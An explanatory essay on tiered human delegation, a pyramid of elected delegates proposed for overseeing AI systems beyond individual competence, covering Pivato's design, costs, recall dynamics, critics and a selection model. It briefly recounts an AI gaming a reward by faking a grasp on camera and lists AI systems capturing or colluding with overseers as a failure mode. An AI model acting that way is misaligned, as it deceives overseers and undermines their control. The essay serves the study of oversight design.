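# Tiered human delegation for overseeing AI that no individual can judge

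## The problem of judging AI beyond one's own competence, and what tiers are meant to add

Tiered human delegation is a way of overseeing AI systems whose work most people cannot check. Members of the public choose delegates from among themselves, those delegates choose a smaller set of delegates, and this repeats until a small body at the top judges the AI. The idea applies indirect election, an old political device in which voters choose people who then choose the office-holder, to the newer technical problem of AI systems doing work that affects everyone but that few people can fully assess.

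In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released four papers on mathematical results found by an internal version of its Claude model. They concern lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A person without mathematical training cannot understand the attack, yet probably depends on whether it threatens those standards. About 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare now relies on ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

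Specialists could judge more of the work, but not all of it. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks early with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards, which makes it completely impractical. The layperson relied on the panel, which itself used AI models to help reach that estimate. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and it left open whether an improved attack could break the standards. The proof-checking program Lean verifies the proofs against formal statements of the results. Someone still has to compare those statements with what the papers claim in ordinary mathematics, and Martin reports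 that only AI models had done so.

Tallinn and Ngo argue in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that the more capable a system is, the harder it becomes to tell whether it behaves as its users intend. They describe an experiment in which a person watched a simulated robot claw through a camera and rewarded the AI each time it seemed to pick up a ball. The AI learned to earn the reward by holding the claw between the ball and the camera, which only looked like a grasp.

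### Terms from three fields

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. Some use it more narrowly. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025), the weaker judge is itself an AI system.

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a *principal*, who assigns a task, and an *agent*, who does it and usually knows more about it. The agent can exploit this knowledge, so the principal needs some way to watch, reward or dismiss the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cautions against applying this theory, or the related one from management, directly to AI. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why a task matters, and can correct a misreading in conversation. Much of what they both understand comes from training and working life and never needs stating. With an AI agent, the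 principal has to state such reasons in advance, in a form that can be inspected later. In tiered delegation, people delegate to other people at every link except the last, where they deal with the AI directly.

*Epistemic democracy* is the study of how well democratic procedures reach correct or good decisions. According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (2015), its defenders justify democracy by the capacity of "the many" to decide correctly. Much of the theory depends on *competence*, the chance that a person judges a question correctly, or a score that represents that chance.

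### The proposal

The public is the first tier. It divides into groups small enough for the members to question one another, and each group chooses one delegate. The delegates form the second tier, divide into groups of their own and choose again. The top tier, which is the last and smallest, judges the AI. The design resembles one that *Pyramidal Democracy* (Pivato, 2007) proposed for making policy.

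The tiers shrink quickly. If N people form groups of size g, tier k has N/g<sup>k−1</sup> members. With ten million adults in groups of ten, the second tier would have one million members and the sixth, the top tier, would have one hundred. This takes five rounds of choosing, and nobody has to compare more than ten people in any round.

Only the top tier judges the AI. In the tiers below, each member of a group judges the group's possible delegates and keeps judging the one the group sends up. The members who chose a delegate are that delegate's *constituents*. They can remove the delegate before any fixed term ends, a power known as *recall*.

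Each group gives its delegate the right to help choose the next tier, so authority passes upward until the top tier has the right to accept the AI's work, reject it or restrict the system on behalf of everyone below. Members of the top tier then explain their verdict to their constituents in the tier beneath, who explain it to theirs, each time in terms the listeners can follow. A *handoff* is any transfer of a report, instruction or judgement between tiers.

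The case for all this machinery is that each person's task should stay within that person's competence. A little arithmetic makes the hope precise, and also marks its limit. Give each tier an average competence score, from c<sub>1</sub> for the public to c<sub>T</sub> for the top tier, and let *a* be the score a judge would need in order to check the AI unaided. The distance a member of the public would have to cover alone is then

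a − c<sub>1</sub> = (c<sub>2</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>) + (c<sub>3</sub> − c<sub>2</sub>) + … + (c<sub>T</sub> − c<sub>T−1</sub>) + (a − c<sub>T</sub>).

Tiers split all but the last part of this distance into short steps, in which people judge others only somewhat more competent than themselves. The top tier must cover the last part, a − c<sub>T</sub>, on its own. Adding tiers shortens that part only if the selection process raises c<sub>T</sub>, which is limited because even the best experts each know only one narrow area, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* points out.

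### Three claims in one

The proposal combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Tiered delegation rests partly on the idea that judging a person is easier than judging that person's work. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts is more credible. Somebody who cannot read a lattice paper can still ask who sits on the review panel, who pays them, how their past verdicts turned out and whether they admit gaps in their knowledge. Whether such signs are good enough is a question about people judging people and does not involve AI.

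A further claim is that repeated selection finds better judges. Pivato calls the pyramid a "powerful meritocratic device" that channels responsibility towards the most committed and competent citizens. Landa and Pevnick (2019) similarly argue that well-designed institutions of ordinary representative democracy produce unusually competent officials through selection (roughly, who gets the office) and treatment (roughly, how holding it affects them). A delegate might judge well because they were the best candidate, or merely because they have the time and the duty to study the question. If treatment matters most, citizens drawn at random and given the same time and duty might judge nearly as well as delegates chosen through five rounds of selection.

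Some experimental evidence points the other way. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Mooers and colleagues on liquid democracy, a system in which any voter may pass a vote to another person. Delegation did worse than majority voting by everyone, and worse than letting people abstain. In those experiments people delegated votes to other people, without tiers or small groups that choose after discussion, so the results are a reason for caution about delegation in general more than evidence against this design.

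The remaining claim is that the threat of removal keeps judges honest. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that legislatures can safely hand power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. All three require the overseer to understand enough of what the overseen body does. Constituents in adjacent tiers may well understand each other well enough for this. But Rost warns that a far more capable AI could understand people much better than they understand it.

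Selection and removal both depend on the ability to judge people, so both fail without it. But either can fail on its own, even when people can judge each other. A group might pick its ablest member and never notice when that delegate takes a bribe. Another group might closely watch a delegate who is honest but not competent enough for the job.

### How it differs from management and from chains of AI systems

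In a company, executives appoint managers, managers appoint staff, and reports travel upwards. In tiered delegation, people instead appoint the overseers above them, can dismiss them, and receive their reports.

Most practical schemes for human oversight of AI follow the company pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity by one or more people who monitor an AI system and intervene when needed, with the aim of reducing the risks of using it for a specific task. It also divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance over many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. But these layers differ by function and timescale, and the organisation, not a group in a lower layer, chooses the people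 in them and trains them.

Other proposals stack AI systems instead of people. Tallinn and Ngo call it "recursive supervision" when one AI supervises a second, which may supervise a third. Their term "delegate" refers to an AI system, not a person. Engels studies nested scalable oversight, in which trusted models oversee a stronger model that, once trusted, helps to oversee a still stronger one. As in tiered human delegation, competence increases at each level, but the models become trusted through testing rather than by vote. The closest match in name is *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a healthcare system in which AI agents at higher tiers review the reasoning of agents at their own tier or below. Human clinicians step in when a case meets preset conditions, mostly when the system rates it as high or critical risk.

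*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research directions, describes an early related approach that mixes people and machines, called *interpretable hierarchical reporting*. The model is the chief executive of a large corporation, who has neither the time nor the technical knowledge to supervise thousands of employees. The executive meets a few managers, reads summaries written at a level the executive can understand, asks for detail where needed and settles a limited number of questions that the managers refer upwards. Each manager reviews other employees in the same way. Critch and Krueger suggest building AI systems to do this "middle management" work. The systems would write reports for humans or other AI systems and leave a paper trail.

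Their argument is about cost. If AI systems come to make vast numbers of business transactions on their own, a government or company without cheap reporting must either slow the business down by putting people back into it or accept a growing risk of losing control. A hierarchy makes the careful option affordable because the amount of supervision can grow exponentially with the hierarchy's depth.

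In a companion proposal, Critch and Krueger consider placing humans at all or most levels of the hierarchy instead of only at the top. They favour this partly because the law already has ways to hold individuals in a chain of command responsible. They compare the arrangement to California's rule that charities with gross annual revenue of $2 million or more must undergo an independent audit. The tax authority could never examine every organisation itself, so auditing firms do so on the taxpayer's behalf.

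That auditor is the nearest thing to a delegate in Critch and Krueger's scheme, but taxpayers can neither choose the auditing firm nor dismiss it. The hierarchy is meant to condense information about what AI systems do, while tiered delegation is meant to find people fit to judge that information and to keep them answerable. The two could work together, with AI-written reports going to a top tier that the public has chosen in stages. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that they do not know how to ensure that a readable report reflects reality and is not a rationalisation. They also worry that institutions might adopt the efficient hierarchy but leave out most of the humans, either to work faster or to avoid accountability.

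### What experiments exist, and where the structure could fail

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no experiment that tested the whole structure on AI, with people choosing delegates through several tiers, the last tier judging an AI system, and constituents able to recall the judges.

The nearest experiment, reported by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, started from the idea that criticising a criticism is easier than criticising the original work. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees. Some answered multiple-choice exam questions. Others read two of these answers, then wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Others did the same with two critiques, and two of the tasks added a further round of critique. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the initial answers to 83% for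 critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% for the further round.

Part of that gain comes from extra effort, because a third-order critique builds on much earlier work. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues also used majority votes among plain answers that took about the same total effort. The vote reached 86% in mathematics, well short of 94%. On a set of visual puzzles the results were close, at 78% for the vote and 80% for critiques of critiques.

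The pattern changed when the answers and earlier critiques came from AI models on tasks where the models outperformed the participants. On mathematics with a small and a large Qwen model, and on English reading with the small one, human accuracy rose up to the second order and then fell at the third. With the large model in mathematics, it went from 44% unaided to 69%, 70% and then 66%. The drops, between 1.6 and 4.7 percentage points, are small enough that they may be noise, but the results don't support the idea that each further level helps. The experiment also assigned people from the same pool to every level at random, so it did not test the claims about selection and removal.

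The structure could go wrong in several places:

- Groups may choose persuasive members over competent ones, since recognising a good judge may itself take expertise.
- Counting votes tier by tier may let a minority of the public control the top tier.
- Handoffs may strip out the details that mattered.
- Overseers may find that checking costs them more than it brings, and stop doing it.
- Voters several tiers down may have too weak a hold on the people at the top.
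- An AI developer, another interested minority or the AI systems themselves may gain control of the overseers (*capture*), or an overseer may privately agree to hide what the overseen party has done (*collusion*).
- The top tier may understand too little of the AI's work, and then provide only what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

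Several of these could happen at once. Rost, writing about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, argues that checks which work independently when the gap in ability is modest begin to fail together when it is very large, because they all depend on the same capacity to see what the powerful party is doing. In a tiered structure, the top tier has most of that capacity.

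## How a pyramid of delegates is built, run and changed

Pivato designed pyramidal democracy for making laws, so its rules are about people choosing other people. The rules are detailed enough to show how millions of citizens could select about a hundred from among themselves, what that would cost, and how quickly those at the bottom could replace those at the top.

### From small groups to a top tier

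Citizens first form groups of at least seven. Pivato expects them to join people with similar political views. Groups have no maximum size, but each newcomer dilutes everyone else's influence, which gives members a reason to keep the group small. Most groups would probably settle at nine or ten, because in a group of exactly seven any member could extract concessions by threatening to leave. Groups can refuse or expel people. Anyone can leave, but a person without a group has no voice until another group accepts them.

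Groups meet regularly, and the rounds of choosing delegates stop when a tier has between B and B² people, where B is the minimum group size. With groups of ten or more, 100 million citizens need at most seven tiers, and the last tier has at most 100 people. If it has 100, each represents about a million citizens.

A delegate who rises further cannot serve two groups at once. Suppose a tier-1 group sends Ana to tier 2, and her new group there sends her to tier 3. Her original group then chooses a substitute, Tom, who takes over its vote in tier 2. Ana answers only to the tier-2 group, where Tom has one of ten votes, so her original group can no longer recall her by itself. It can replace Tom with someone who wants to recall her, but that person still has to persuade a majority of the tier-2 group.

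The same rule applies at every tier. Only a group in tier 6 can remove a member of the top tier, and six votes in a group of ten are enough. Members of the public who want that person removed have to win six majorities in a row, starting with their own group.

### What it would cost

Pivato assumes that serving in tier 5 or above is a full-time job and that each tier below takes a fifth as much time as the one above it. Pivato would pay delegates their previous wage in proportion to the time they serve, because a flat rate might not attract doctors or engineers. The rates would change if too few or too many people accepted promotion.

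| Tier | Members | Time per person | Pay, as a share of own wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 3 to 4 hours a year | none |
| 2 | 10 million | about 80 minutes a month | 1/125 |
| 3 | 1 million | about 7 hours a month | 1/25 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 8 hours a week | 1/5 |
| 5 and above | 10,000 in all | 40 hours a week | full wage |

The payments total 136,000 average wages if each person is counted only at the highest tier they reach. More than half of this goes to tier 2, which has millions of members who each do little. Pivato doubles the total to 272,000 average wages to allow for the work that delegates would otherwise have done. This is about 0.27% of the labour output of the 100 million.

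Pivato's figure includes payments to delegates and leaves out the first tier's unpaid hours, which are worth another 144,000 average wages. An economist might prefer to count only people's time, since the payments just move money from taxpayers to delegates. Counting everyone's time and no payments gives 0.28%, almost the same answer. The weak point is the hours, which are assumed. If tiers 2 to 4 needed twice as long because the subject was harder than ordinary politics, Pivato's method would give 0.52%. A country could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on overseeing one technology.

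### How one dismissal can set off others

A drawback of easy recall is that one dismissal could set off a chain of them. When a group replaces its delegate, it also changes the membership of the group above, which may tip the majority there against that group's own delegate.

Pivato models this with three quantities. Let v be the rate at which a group replaces its delegate for reasons of its own, N the number of members in a group, and a the chance that a replacement triggers another one tier up. A group in tier 2 has N members, each sent by a group below that makes v replacements a year. Together they trigger aNv extra replacements, on top of the v that the tier-2 group makes anyway. Applying the same step at every tier gives

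r<sub>t</sub> = v + aN·r<sub>t−1</sub>, starting from r<sub>1</sub> = v,

and so, for a group in tier T,

r<sub>T</sub> = v(1 + aN + (aN)<sup>2</sup> + … + (aN)<sup>T−1</sup>).

In the seven-tier example, groups in tier 6 fill the top tier. The table shows how often one top seat would change hands with groups of ten. The last column applies if a group left to itself would replace its delegate once every four years.

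| Chance a | Turnover of a top seat | A new member about every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 2v | 2 years |
| 0.1 | 6v | 8 months |
| 0.2 | 63v | 23 days |

The dividing line is a = 1/N. Below it, disturbances fade as they travel upwards, and well above it they grow with every tier.

Nobody has measured a. As a rough guide, if a group of nine chooses between two candidates and each member is equally likely to back either, replacing one member at random would change the winner about 14% of the time. That is slightly more than 1/9, so evenly divided groups would be unstable. Pivato expects like-minded groups that settle most things by consensus, and expects upper tiers to be calmer because their members were partly chosen for their skill at compromise. Both would lower turnover. But the formula is for groups that act independently, and Pivato concedes that a nationwide controversy could unsettle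 many of them at once, as a serious AI accident probably would.

Pivato's remedy is a pair of delays. A group must wait a set number of days before replacing its delegate, so that tempers can cool. The new delegate then cannot vote in the tier above for a further period, so a group that replaces its delegate temporarily loses its vote there. Pivato doesn't specify the lengths but wants them as short as stability allows, since each day of delay makes delegates less accountable. If both were 30 days, removing a member of the top tier would take 330 days when discontent began in the public and rose one group at a time, and the successor could not vote for another 30 days.

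Groups can also break up, with similar effects. A group that falls below seven members dissolves unless it recruits quickly. In Pivato's example, it has 32 days with six members, eight with five and two with four, and a group of three dissolves at once. When a group dissolves, its delegate loses their seat in the group above, which may then fall below seven as well. The deadlines shorten steeply so that a group ends quickly if a few extremists have driven everybody else away, but has more time if it has lost only one person.

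### Other pyramids

The idea is much older than Pivato's version. In 1660, Harrington's *The Rota* proposed a republic in which the elders of each parish would elect deputies from among themselves every year. Shalom's *Decision-Making in a Good Society* (2021) proposes "nested councils" as the political system of a post-capitalist society. From the opposite end of the political spectrum, Foldvary and Minola's *Cellular Democracy as a Necessary Condition* (2020) proposes "cellular democracy" to keep campaign money out of elections and to weaken central planning.

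| Design | Group at the base | How the next tier forms | Who can remove a delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivato | 7 or more people who choose each other | One delegate from each group | The immediate group, at any time |
| Harrington | The elders of a parish | One elder in five; parishes with about 100 deputies between them form a "hundred" | The term ends after a year |
| Shalom | A council of perhaps 25 to 40 | One delegate from each council | The sending council, at any time; delegates also rotate |
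| Foldvary and Minola | A neighbourhood of 500 to 1,000, which elects a council | One representative and one alternate from each of about 20 councils | Any level that elected the person, down to the first council |

Shalom wants councils small enough for everyone to join the discussion but large enough to contain different opinions and limit the number of layers. If half the population are adults, five layers of 25-member councils can cover a society of 19 million, and five layers of 40-member councils can cover 200 million. Larger groups mean fewer layers between the public and the top, but people learn less about each other in them. A two-hour meeting gives each member twelve minutes to speak in a group of ten, but only three in a group of forty. Foldvary and Minola's neighbourhood is an electorate rather than a discussion group, and is small enough for a candidate to knock on every door.

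Their rule on recall differs most from Pivato's. A representative who rises is in effect on leave from every council below. If any of those councils withdraws its support, the representative loses every seat above it. The council of a single neighbourhood could therefore remove a member of the national legislature, and its own voters could replace that council. This gives people at the bottom much more control, but a judge of AI who reached a correct but unpopular verdict could lose the post over a local quarrel. Pivato's rule protects that judge but leaves nearly everyone without a direct say.

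There is little practical experience to support any of this. Foldvary and Minola say that no complete example of cellular democracy exists, though some American labour unions and regional agencies elect their boards in a partly similar way.

### Whether delegates should follow instructions

A delegate with a *bound mandate* votes as the group instructed, while one with a *free mandate* may change position after hearing the discussion in the tier above. In *Collective Decision-Making and Supervision in a Communist Society*, Machover (2009) draws a related distinction between delegates, who carry their group's majority opinion upwards and can be recalled at any time, and representatives, who serve a fixed term and vote as they see fit.

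Shalom and Pivato would let delegates vote as they judge best (a free mandate) and let the groups that sent them recall them. Shalom argues that if delegates arrived with their votes already fixed, the upper council would have nothing to discuss and computer messages could replace it. Circumstances also change, as when Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1940 to keep the United States out of the war, then asked Congress to declare war thirteen months later, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Pivato adds that an upper group's consensus should usually prevail over the view of the group below, because its members have probably discussed the matter more thoroughly. Pivato also cites a theorem by Berg and Paroush in which extra tiers reduce accuracy when delegates only repeat their group's vote.

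Recall can take much of this freedom back, however. A commenter on *ParPolity* (2013), an Equality by Lot blog post about Shalom's plan, pointed out that discussion is supposed to change minds, but delegates who change theirs must either vote for what they now believe and risk removal, or vote against their own judgement. Shalom's safeguards help somewhat. Delegates keep returning to the council that sent them, and lower councils can read the record of what the higher ones discussed. Delegates can then explain why they changed their minds, but the explanation only helps if their constituents can follow it. Constituents often can in ordinary politics, but they may not be able to when the reason is a technical test of an AI system.

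### What critics of nested councils object to

Machover's main complaint is that a pyramid can overrule the majority. If thirteen councils narrowly favour a policy and twelve overwhelmingly oppose it, their delegates would pass it by 13 to 12, although most citizens are against it. Each tier also weakens the individual vote. Machover calculates that in a five-tier pyramid where delegates vote as their groups decide, a citizen's chance of settling the outcome is almost 60% lower than in a referendum.

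Shalom proposes sending close votes back to the councils below, along with any question that enough citizens or lower councils ask to decide themselves. The upper councils would then settle only fairly uncontroversial matters. This works for a policy that everybody can form a view on, but not for a close vote on whether an AI system is safe, since most people cannot judge that for themselves, which is why the pyramid exists.

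Machover also points out that people who belong to both a local council and a workplace council would vote twice. Shalom replied in New Politics' *Machover on Collective Decision-Making* (2009) that a workplace council only makes proposals to the wider society. Likewise, women who vote in a women's caucus do not gain a second vote in the organisation it belongs to. That seems right as long as workplace councils have no seats in the main pyramid.

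A more practical worry is that if few people attend, an active minority's view will go upwards as the whole group's. Gar Lipow, writing for ZNetwork, gives some discouraging figures. At its peak, the participatory budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, drew about 8% of the population to its neighbourhood meetings. Turnout averages between 2% and 20% at open town meetings in New England, and was between 20% and 50% at neighbourhood councils in Rojava, in northern Syria. These bodies had different purposes, and Lipow doesn't report that any of them paid people to attend. But Pivato would not pay the first tier either, and that is where ordinary people's attendance matters most.

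Lipow doubts that local groups could control the upper tiers even with full attendance, because members would have too much to follow. California alone passed about 1,200 laws in 2022. A pyramid that dealt only with AI would cover a narrower but harder subject.

A post on Econlib (2008) calls Shalom's plan "an architecture for dictatorship", and several readers compared it to the Soviet Union, whose name comes from the Russian word for council. Foldvary and Minola reply that the Communist Party ran the Soviet system from above, so that system does not discredit the original idea of councils. But such a takeover may be a general danger. Lipow cites researchers who found that in Rojava the party and the military made the real decisions while the communes handed out bread and gas cylinders. Rojava was under constant attack, so this is weak evidence about peacetime, but it does show that a right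 to recall delegates is worth little if the delegates don't hold the power.

Machover would keep the pyramid but add a second chamber that citizens elect directly, so that neither could decide alone. Shalom would instead draw "council courts" at random from the population, with terms of perhaps two years, to check whether councils had violated basic rights.

### A version for overseeing AI

Searches in December 2026 found no published plan for using such a pyramid to oversee AI. One possible version, new and untested, would combine parts of these designs with some extra rules.

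In a seven-tier pyramid, only the 1,000 members of tier 6 have delegates who judge AI. Members of the first five tiers have delegates who choose other people, so they need different evidence, none of which requires technical knowledge. A group in these tiers would want to know whom its delegate supported in the tier above, what reasons the delegate gave at the time, how those choices turned out, and whether the delegate has any money or job prospects from an AI company.

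A tier-6 group would also need a record of verdicts. For each case, it should list the question, the evidence the judge asked for, the verdict, how confident the judge was, who disagreed, and what happened later. Because many outcomes will never become clear, the top tier could also judge some cases whose answers the organisers know but the judges don't. This would give constituents a score they could understand without being able to do the work themselves.

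Such scores accumulate slowly. If a group kept only judges who got at least 18 of 20 cases right, it would dismiss about a third of those who are right 90% of the time and keep about a fifth of those who are right 80% of the time. Monthly votes on the quality of a judge's verdicts would therefore mostly reward luck. It may be better to hold those votes about once a year, after several dozen scored cases, and to allow recall at any time for misconduct that constituents can recognise, such as a hidden payment or repeated absence. In the lower tiers, Pivato's hours would allow the public to meet twice a year and tier 2 to meet briefly each month.

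Secrecy complicates this, since some evidence about AI systems will be dangerous or commercially sensitive. Pivato would keep complete records from about tier 4 upwards but let a group that meets in private withhold them for up to two years. A judge of AI could do a lot of harm in that time, so the members of tier 6 could instead read the confidential record immediately, under the same duty of secrecy as the judges, and pass down a summary. Giving 1,000 people access to sensitive material would be a security risk, but without that access nobody could sensibly use the power to recall the top tier.

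A hundred people cannot check everything that AI systems produce, so the top tier would do better to decide a few large questions: what evidence a developer must provide, whether a system may be used for a particular purpose, under what limits, and when to suspend it. Companies, hospitals and other users would still supervise daily work. Machover argues that the people who make decisions should also monitor how others carry them out, because nobody may do a task that belongs to everyone in general. The top tier would therefore check, with help from specialist auditors, whether developers had kept to its limits.

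The lower tiers could instruct judges on questions of value but should leave them free to follow the evidence on questions of fact. Pivato separates these two kinds of disagreement, and AI decisions usually involve both. For example, whether a medical system misses one tumour in a hundred is a question of fact, while whether patients should accept that rate in return for shorter waiting times is a question of values. A close vote about values could go back to the lower tiers, as Shalom suggests. A close vote about facts should lead to more tests, with the existing limits staying in place meanwhile.

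Neither process is fast enough for an emergency. The top tier would need the power to suspend a system immediately, perhaps with the votes of only a third of its members. It would then have a month to confirm or lift the suspension by majority vote. This would sometimes stop a harmless system, and developers could reasonably complain about the cost.

Pivato would try pyramids first in clubs and student groups, then on company boards and in towns, before any country adopted one. Even then, the legislature could at first overrule the pyramid by a simple majority, and the majority required would rise by half a percentage point a year until it reached about two-thirds after 33 years. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable. The top tier's authority over AI could instead grow with its record. The top tier would start by publishing advice, and would gain binding power over one use of AI at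 a time if its members judged the known cases better than a panel of randomly chosen citizens given the same time and training.

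## Whether each tier chooses more competent judges

Choosing delegates in tiers takes far more effort than a lottery, so it is worthwhile only if it selects better judges. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), James Madison argued that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views" because voters would pick people wise enough to see the country's true interest. But he also warned that the effect "may be inverted" if schemers win votes by intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters.

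Madison relied on large electoral districts to protect against schemers. A pyramid instead starts with groups of about ten, where members can question a candidate in person and fame and advertising matter less. But a schemer in a group of ten has to win over only six people to get a majority.

### Why selection might compound

Pivato gives several reasons why small groups should choose better than mass electorates. Candidates don't need campaign money. Members share a political outlook, so they can compare candidates on competence, and they may have known each other for years. Each tier should contain more competent people than the one below, and they should be better at spotting competence. Pivato also argues that several rounds of choosing would improve on one, even if each group chose no better than an ordinary electorate.

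Pivato does not test these arguments, and the last one holds only if groups do better than chance. Pivato also complains that ordinary discussion in "random or self-assembled groups" gives too much influence to the most confident and charismatic speakers. The pyramid's groups are self-assembled too, so it partly shares this problem and has to overcome it.

In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick call well-designed representative government an acceptable form of *epistocracy*, a system that gives more power to people with special competence. Part of the benefit comes from holding office. An official's vote is far more likely to decide an outcome than a citizen's, so officials have more reason to study the question, and the prospect of losing office discourages self-dealing. Landa and Pevnick think both effects are necessary, since power without accountability,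 which is what a lottery would give officials, may only increase the temptation to misuse it.

The rest of the benefit comes from selection, to which Landa and Pevnick attach conditions. Voters need good information about officials' performance and challengers' records. The candidates must differ enough for the choice to matter, and the pool must be open to everyone. Term limits do harm because they remove good officials along with bad ones. Landa and Pevnick concede that many existing democracies fall well short of these conditions, and that elections in large countries may favour the ambitious and shameless.

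In Landa and Pevnick's mechanism, selection improves over time because voters see how an official's term turned out before they keep or replace the official. In Pivato's, selection repeats across tiers, and all the rounds could take place within a few months, before any delegate has produced results. Members of a new pyramid would therefore choose delegates on impressions alone. They could learn from outcomes only after the pyramid had run for some years, and only if the outcomes were visible.

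Landa and Pevnick also discuss the objection that the most competent people may share a bias. For example, highly educated people might tolerate more risk. The people who know most about AI may likewise be unusually enthusiastic about it, or hope to work for an AI company. Landa and Pevnick answer that voters will notice the worse results and replace the biased officials. With AI, voters may notice too late, because a judge who tolerates too much risk can look successful until the first serious accident.

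### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how much depends on the quality of people's impressions. All its inputs are assumptions.

Suppose competence at judging AI follows a bell curve in the public, so about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average. People form random groups of ten, and each group sends up the person who seems most competent. Let r be the correlation between how competent people seem and how competent they are. It is 1 if groups judge competence perfectly and 0 if their choices are no better than chance. The person sent up is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in how competent they seem, so their true competence is on average 1.54r standard deviations above the mean.

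The next tier starts from this higher average, but its members differ less from each other because they have all passed the same filter. If s<sub>t</sub> is the standard deviation in tier t, starting from s<sub>1</sub> = 1, then

gain in round t = 1.54 × r × s<sub>t</sub>, and s<sub>t+1</sub> = s<sub>t</sub> × √(1 − 0.66r²).

Six rounds reduce a public of 100 million to a top tier of 100. The table shows the average competence of those who remain, in standard deviations above or below the public's average.

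| How groups choose | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 6 rounds, if every group makes the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (r = 0.5) | +0.8 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Poorly (r = 0.3) | +0.5 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| No better than chance (r = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By confidence, where confident people are slightly less competent (r = −0.2) | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

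At r = 0.5, a typical member of the top tier would be more competent than about 9,999 in 10,000 members of the public. Even at r = 0.3, they would be more competent than about 199 in 200. So Pivato is right that weak selection can add up over repeated rounds. But repetition amplifies the effect of whatever trait the groups reward. If they reward confidence, and more confident people tend to be slightly less competent, six rounds produce a top tier that is less competent than a random sample of the public.

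The final column matters because the others assume that each group forms a fresh impression, so luck in one round doesn't help in the next. But a charming speaker will probably charm every group. If the same misleading trait works every time, six rounds only find the most impressive person in each million. With r = 0.5, the top tier would be 2.4 standard deviations above average in competence and 4.2 above in the misleading trait. A single written exam with the same correlation would find judges of about the same quality with much less effort. Extra tiers are worth having only if later groups catch what earlier groups missed, which probably requires new evidence at each tier.

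Two further assumptions make the pyramid look more effective. The table keeps r constant, although similar people are harder to tell apart. If the errors in people's impressions stay the same size instead, r falls from 0.5 to 0.38 by the sixth round, and the total gain is 3.4 rather than 3.7. The table also treats choosing people, which the lower tiers do, and judging AI, which the top tier does, as the same skill. If groups look for good choosers in the first five rounds and for a good judge of AI only in the last, and the two skills correlate at 0.5, the total gain drops to 2.3.

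A more serious difficulty is that people may not recognise competence beyond a certain level. Suppose everyone can tell who is above the public's average but cannot rank the people above it. The first round then raises average competence by 0.8 standard deviations, and the other five add nothing. If the members of each tier can tell who is above their own tier's average, every round keeps the better half. After six rounds, the top tier comes from the best one in 64 and averages 2.5 standard deviations above the public. The case for many tiers therefore depends heavily on Pivato's assumption that abler people are better at spotting ability.

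### Whether people recognise greater competence

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on liquid democracy, where people who receive votes can pass them on again. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments with 168 people in groups of 14 to 50, whose members already knew each other. Each task consisted of eight questions on one topic, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results. Before seeing the questions, participants either chose to answer them or named a peer to answer for them. At the end, they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could measure everyone's competence.

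Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases. Less competent participants delegated more often, though the correlation was only 0.17. Those who delegated tended to choose more competent peers. When the researchers split participants into four bands by competence, this tendency appeared in every band, including the lowest, but was not statistically significant in one.

This suggests that people can often find someone better than themselves, which is encouraging for tiered delegation. But friends learn without trying which of them follow football, and they are less likely to know who would judge a safety test well. Participants also received no reward for good choices, and the experiments measured a general tendency, from which we can't tell what r would be in a group of ten. In one experiment, more than half the votes went to a single participant.

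It is also unclear whether the delegation improved decisions. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy was more likely than direct voting to produce the correct answer. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022), Mooers, Campbell and colleagues point out that there were few data points and the improvement was not statistically significant.

In their experiments, Mooers, Alessandra Casella and colleagues told participants who the experts were, so they didn't have to find them. In the first, 300 people, mostly undergraduates, had to work out which of two boxes held a prize. An expert received a hint that was right 70% of the time. Everyone else's hint was right between 50% and 70% of the time, and they knew the exact figure. A group of five had one expert and a group of fifteen had three.

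Someone whose hint is right 60% of the time can vote more accurately by deferring to an expert whose hint is right 70% of the time, but each delegated vote also discards an independent piece of information. In a group of five, the majority is right 71.7% of the time if everyone votes, but only 70% of the time if the four non-experts all defer to the expert. The best strategy is to delegate only when one's own hint is right less than about 54% of the time, which raises the group's accuracy to 73.1%.

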